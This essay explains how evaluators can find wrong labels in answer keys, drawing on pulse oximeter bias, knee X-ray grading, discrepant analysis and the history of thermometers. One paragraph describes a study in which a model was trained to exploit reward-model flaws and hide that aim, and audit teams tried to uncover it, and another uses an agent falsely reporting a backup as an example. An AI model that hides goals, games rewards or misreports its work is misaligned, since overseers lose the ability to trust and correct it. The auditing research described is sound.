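Item response theory probably wouldn't have exposed the oximeter error on an ordinary ward. Each patient would be an item, the SpO2 reading would be the label, and other instruments would be the test takers. Standard oximeters share the fault, so they would tend to agree with the label when it was wrong. The test takers would have to include instruments without the fault, such as a laser oximeter. Such instruments could prove accurate on light-skinned patients, and their disagreement with SpO2 on dark-skinned patients would then stand out.

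*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) offers a faster way to find questions whose results conflict with those on the rest of a test. But it doesn't address questions that work differently for different groups of test takers, which are the closest equivalent in exam theory to an oximeter that reads higher on dark skin.

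Confident learning would fail because the label error depends on the patient's skin tone as well as on whether oxygen is low. A classifier that could detect skin tone might learn to predict "acceptable" for dark-skinned patients with low oxygen, and its predictions would then match the wrong labels.

Checking whether readings changed with something that shouldn't affect them could have exposed the oximeter's fault. The color of a pig's skin and nail polish on a glass slide do not change the oxygen in the blood, so the differences researchers found in those two experiments were enough to reveal a fault without a blood test. Tests that rewrite a message in another dialect apply the same check to AI graders.

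## Checking labels against evidence from outside the evaluation

An arterial blood test can reveal an oximeter's error because the co-oximeter that measures the blood sample doesn't shine its light through skin. Its own errors have other causes, so the two devices are unlikely to be wrong about the same patient in the same way. A second oximeter with the same kind of lamps would be much less useful as a check, even if it were slightly more accurate than the first.

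Suppose an answer key for 1,000 yes-or-no questions is wrong on 60 of them. A second reference that is wrong on 100 questions, for unrelated reasons, will share about 6 of the key's errors and differ from the key on the other 54. A third reference is wrong on only 50 questions, but the key is wrong on all 50 too, so comparing them reveals just 10 of the key's errors. The less accurate reference reveals over five times as many. It also differs from the key on about 94 correct labels, so someone still has to check each disagreement.

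Whether a reference is independent depends on the error being checked for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands, so to avoid the apparent circularity, one can first check it against a thermometer that works on another principle, such as the pressure of a gas held at constant volume.

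### Measurements, proofs, outcomes and planted behavior

Arterial blood sampling measures oxygen saturation directly, and it works best when researchers control the conditions. In their 2024 preprint about the OpenOximetry dataset, *Open Access Data Repository and Common Data Model for Pulse Oximeter Performance*, Fong, Lipnick and colleagues point out that hospital patients' saturation rarely stays between 70% and 88% for long before staff intervene, so their records contain few stable readings in that range. A laboratory can hold a volunteer's saturation steady there while staff draw the blood.

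With an AI agent, a direct measurement means inspecting what the agent did. If the agent reports that it has backed up a database, a grader who reads only the report may believe it. Opening the backup file would show whether the report is true.

In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check a proof once someone has written the statement and the proof in a formal language. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules, so a confident style, which can sway a human or model grader, makes no difference.

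A formal proof can mislead an evaluator if the formal statement doesn't match the original question. For example, in ordinary arithmetic, if a − b = 0, then a = b. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0, and the same claim about natural numbers is false. A program could validly disprove the Lean version, and an evaluator who trusted that result would change a correct answer key. Someone who understands the question therefore has to compare it with the formal version. This should preferably not be the model that wrote the proof, since a model that misread the question may well have mistranslated it too.

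For other labels, evaluators can wait for the outcome and compare the label with it. If graders rate election forecasts by how well the arguments hold together, the vote count later provides a label that doesn't depend on the graders' taste. But records of outcomes can be incomplete, as arrest records are, and outcomes can have many causes, as deaths after hidden hypoxemia do. An outcome may also go unrecorded because of the label. A clinic that sends home everyone with an acceptable oximeter reading may never learn what happened to them.

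Hidden motives are hard to measure in any of these ways, so researchers sometimes build a model whose correct label they know in advance. A simple example is the model that gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score replies during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to keep this aim secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams worked out the hidden aim, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

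Here the label comes from the model's training, not from anyone's reading of its replies. Researchers still have to confirm that the training worked, because a model can learn something narrower than they intended. A behavior planted this way may also be easier to detect than one that arises naturally, so a detector's success rate on planted behaviors probably overestimates its success rate on natural ones.

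### Knee pain that X-ray grades didn't explain

A second reference can expose a fault in the first even if nobody regards the second as the truth. A team from Stanford, Harvard and other American universities showed this in a 2021 study of knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists grade the disease's severity from X-rays on the 0-to-4 Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Black patients in the US report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade, and earlier research had pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress. That conclusion holds only if the grades capture whatever is wrong inside the knee. But the scale dates from the 1950s, and its developers worked with White British populations.

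The team had X-rays and pain surveys from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. On a pain scale of 0 to 100, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on average than other patients. To find out how much of this gap the X-rays could explain, the team fitted an equation of the form

pain = constant + g × (1 if the patient is Black, 0 if not) + s × severity

where g is the gap that remains between patients whose knees look equally bad. With the radiologists' grades as the measure of severity, g was 9.7 points, so the grades explained only 9% of the gap.

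The team then trained a neural network on 2,877 of the patients to predict reported pain from the X-ray alone, and used it to make predictions for the other 1,295. When the team measured severity with these predictions, a gap of 6.1 points remained, so the predictions explained 43% of the original gap. They also explained more of the gap in pain than the grades did between income groups (32% compared with 16%) and between education groups (30% compared with 8%).

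An X-ray doesn't show whether someone is stressed or lonely, so if a network can predict part of the extra pain from the image, the image probably contains signs of that pain that the grades leave out. Alternatively, the network may have recognized patients' race from their X-rays and used it to guess their pain. Its predictions were better than the grades even within racial groups, but it could still have used race along with real damage.

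Retraining the network without any Black patients was a better test, although the team did it mainly to see whether diverse training data helped. The retrained network could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grades.

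Data from later visits gave further support. Among patients who started with the same level of pain, those whose predicted pain was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at follow-up.

Reported pain alone is a poor measure of arthritis, because stress and isolation can also affect it. It was useful here because those influences have little to do with what a radiologist misses in an X-ray. A network trained only to reproduce the grades could have scored very well while missing the same things.

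The study's network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades, and left more than half of the racial gap unexplained. The team couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using, so the study shows that the grades missed something but doesn't identify it. The team also estimated that using the network's predictions to select candidates for knee replacement would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify from 11% to 22%. It calls that analysis speculative because it had no data on how surgeons decide.

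### Why checking only the disagreements inflates scores

Using outside evidence only where a model and the answer key disagree makes the model look better than it is. Medical statisticians call this practice *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. It is tempting because good outside evidence is hard to get.

Suppose a test of 1,000 items has 60 wrong answer keys. The model gives the true answer on 40 of those items and repeats the key's error on the other 20. It is right on 860 of the 940 items with correct keys. Experts then review all 120 items where the model and the key disagree, and correct every wrong key they find.

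| Item | Number | Matches the key before review | Matches the key after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key right, model right | 860 | Yes | Yes |
| Key right, model wrong | 80 | No | No |
| Key wrong, model right | 40 | No | Yes |
| Key wrong, model repeats its error | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 1,000 | 88% | 92% |

The model's true accuracy is 90%, because it gave the true answer on 860 + 40 items. The original score was too low because the model lost credit for 40 right answers and gained credit for only 20 wrong ones. The review gives back the 40 and never looks at the 20. In the notation of the earlier formula, where a is true accuracy, e the share of wrong labels and m the share of those on which the system repeats the error,

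score after the review = a + e·m

which is 0.90 + 0.06 × 1/3, or 92%. The revised score can't be too low if the experts make no mistakes, and it is exactly right only if the model never repeats the key's errors.

The revised key is also unfair to other models. The first model shares all 20 of the key's remaining errors. A second model with a true accuracy of 91% that answers those 20 items correctly would score 89%, three points below the first model, even though the second model is more accurate.

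In an example from the FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Investigators check the other nine against a reference standard, which matches the new test on eight of them. Once they change the older test's results to match the reference standard, agreement rises to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agree, and six of those seven have the disease. The new test detects 44 of 51 cases, or 86%, but in the revised results it appears to detect 45 of 46, or 98%.

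Settling the nine disagreements by coin toss would probably have raised the agreement too, because this kind of revision can add agreements but can't remove any.

The FDA advises companies not to report the revised figures, and the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* describes the method as biased and typically not recommended. Investigating disagreements can still be worthwhile. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, researchers ran further tests on samples with conflicting results and reported the findings without changing the original accuracy figures.

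AI developers face the same problem when reviewers check only the labels that conflict with strong models' answers, as in the study of word senses, or start from the tasks that a model failed, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Correcting those labels improves the test, but a model's score on the corrected labels may be too high, especially if its own answers were used to select labels for review.

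### Sampling the agreements as well

The FDA's remedy is to apply the reference standard to at least some of the agreements too. In the 1,000-item example, experts could check all 120 disagreements and a random 220 of the 880 agreements. On average, they would find 5 wrong keys among the 220. Since they checked a quarter of the agreements, this implies about 20 wrong keys among all 880. Subtracting those 20 items, or 2% of the total, lowers the 92% to the correct figure of 90%.

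Because the sample is small, finding 5 errors in 220 items is compatible with an error rate of roughly 1% to 5%, which puts the model's true accuracy between 87% and 91%. That range is wide, but it still shows that 92% is too high.

The experts should see both kinds of item mixed together, without the key's answer or the model's. An expert who knows that the key and a strong model agree on an answer will probably be less likely to question it.

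A random sample can still miss errors that cluster in a small group. Suppose 160 of the 880 agreements are on translated questions, and these contain 15 of the 20 shared errors. A random sample of 220 would include only about 40 translated questions, with perhaps 4 wrong keys among them. If the experts suspect that translation causes errors, they can instead check 110 translated questions and 110 others. They should then find about 10 wrong keys in the first group and 1 in the second, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. To estimate the overall error rate, they have to weight each group by its share of the 880 agreements. Pooling the 220 without weights would give an error rate of about 5%, when the true rate is 2.3%.

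The number of items to check depends mainly on how small a difference matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

items, where p1 and p2 are the expected shares of wrong labels in the two groups. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 reflects the significance level and 0.84 the chance of detection.

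| Wrong labels in the two groups | Items to check in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 9% | About 110 |
| 2% and 6% | About 370 |
| 2% and 3% | About 3,800 |

The top row is close to the translation example, and the middle row uses the error rates of patient groups A and B from the earlier example. At half an hour per item, checking the middle row's items would take one expert about nine weeks of full-time work. The bottom row would take well over a year and a half, so looking for a difference that small would be practical for few evaluations. The formula is only rough when the expected number of wrong labels in a group is just one or two, as in the top row, so checking some extra items would be sensible there.

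If a check of n randomly chosen labels finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 correct labels, with no errors among them, to be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong.

### When nobody recorded the variable

Experts can't split a sample by skin tone, or by anything else, if nobody recorded it, and hospital systems often had no obvious place to record skin tone. Fong and colleagues considered storing their oximeter data in a standard health-record format with 37 tables and 394 fields. They designed their own format partly because measurements of skin color and finger size didn't fit easily into the standard one. Their laboratory typically measures skin color three times at each spot on the body in every session.

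AI evaluators are often better placed than oximeter researchers because they still have the items they evaluated. They can reread a saved reply and note its dialect or whether it opens with a warning, whereas researchers can no longer measure the skin of a patient who left the hospital in 2015. Evaluators need to do this only for the sample under review, but it is possible only if developers keep the full text as well as the scores. Facts about the people who wrote the labels, such as their first language, may be impossible to recover.

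If the variable is lost, evaluators can use a stand-in, such as race for skin tone, but they will need a larger sample. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong in one group and 6% in another of the same size, and the stand-in puts a fifth of each group's items in the wrong group. The measured rates are then 2.8% and 5.2%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, and detecting it takes about 1,040 items per group instead of 370.

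Even when nobody suspects a particular variable, a plain random sample gives the overall error rate, and the experts can look for something the wrong labels have in common. They should then test their guess on fresh items, because any handful of errors is likely to have something in common by chance.

### Does every reference need another?

A second reference used to check labels may also be wrong, even if it is a co-oximeter. In one experiment, researchers tested pairs of identical co-oximeters from five manufacturers on 72 blood samples from 12 volunteers. They had no better instrument for measuring the true saturation, so they measured how much the two machines in each pair disagreed. The difference was up to 2.6 points at a saturation of about 97%, 4.3 points at 85% and 4.6 points at 75%.

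*Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles* explains that some hospital machines calculate oxygen saturation from other measurements, such as the blood's acidity and oxygen pressure, instead of measuring it directly. In one study of more than 3,000 samples, calculated and measured values differed by about 2% when oxygen pressure was high, but by 20% or more when it was low. Hospital records that don't show whether saturation was measured or calculated are therefore a less reliable reference than they seem.

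A disagreement of 4 points between co-oximeters mostly doesn't undermine studies of a skin-tone error of 1 to 3 points, because a co-oximeter's error shouldn't depend on the patient's skin. Suppose a pulse oximeter reads 1 point too high in light skin and 3 points too high in dark skin. If the co-oximeter reads 2 points too low, those errors will look like 3 and 5 points, but the gap between them will still be 2. A false gap could appear if dark-skinned patients' blood tended to go to different co-oximeters, but researchers can guard against this by comparing patients whose blood went to the same one. The co-oximeter's error would still change the absolute figures, including A_RMS and the rate of occult hypoxemia.

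Co-oximeters also had their own reference. According to *The trouble with properly describing the oxygen-transport-related quantities*, a method based on gas pressure long remained the gold standard while scientists developed ways to measure saturation with light. *To coox or not to coox* describes how such methods release gases from the blood in a closed system and use the gas laws to calculate the share of oxygen. These methods don't depend on how blood absorbs light, so they don't share a co-oximeter's optical faults. But the gas laws involve temperature, so the results depend on a thermometer that also had to be checked.

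The philosopher Hasok Chang has studied how scientists tested thermometers before they had one they could trust. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on Chang's book of the same name, describes the problem. A thermometer converts something visible, such as the height of a liquid, into a temperature, but testing that conversion seems to require already knowing the temperature. The liquid also affected the reading. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water could all agree at 0°C and 100°C, but when the mercury one showed 50°C, the alcohol one showed 44°C and the water one 26°C.

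In 1772, Jean-André De Luc published tests in which he mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated the temperature each mixture should have. When the calculated temperature was 50°C, halfway between melting ice and boiling water, a mercury thermometer read about 48°C, closer than one filled with any other liquid he tried. But he assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, which later scientists disputed.

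Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, found a test that didn't need this assumption. He checked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, since a thing can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers failed the test, because when an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass showed 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass showed 354°C. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Two of them, filled with air at different densities, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

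Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer, but it couldn't prove that one was accurate. Three oximeters with the same fault would pass it. The test was still more informative than comparing identical instruments, because he varied the density of the air, which might have affected the readings. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that he could always have varied something else, and at some point had to judge that the agreement was good enough to proceed.

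He even used a mercury thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in his air thermometer's narrow tubes. He had shown that mercury thermometers were unreliable at high temperatures, but the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result. Chang calls this approach *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start with an imperfect instrument, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. According to NYU's slides on the later chapters, Chang compares this to wearing scratched glasses, through which the wearer can still see the scratches.

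An answer key can improve in the same way. Models trained partly on flawed data can still be used to find suspicious labels, which experts can then check by experiment or proof. The corrected key makes it easier to judge which models to rely on in the next round. This avoids circularity as long as the experts use evidence that went into neither the models nor the old key.

Regnault's test relies on there being one true value. If two chemists disagree about the boiling point of a pure liquid at a given pressure, at least one is wrong, and a better measurement can show which. Some safety labels, such as those on the credit-score reply, may have no true value, in which case no further reference can settle a disagreement about them.
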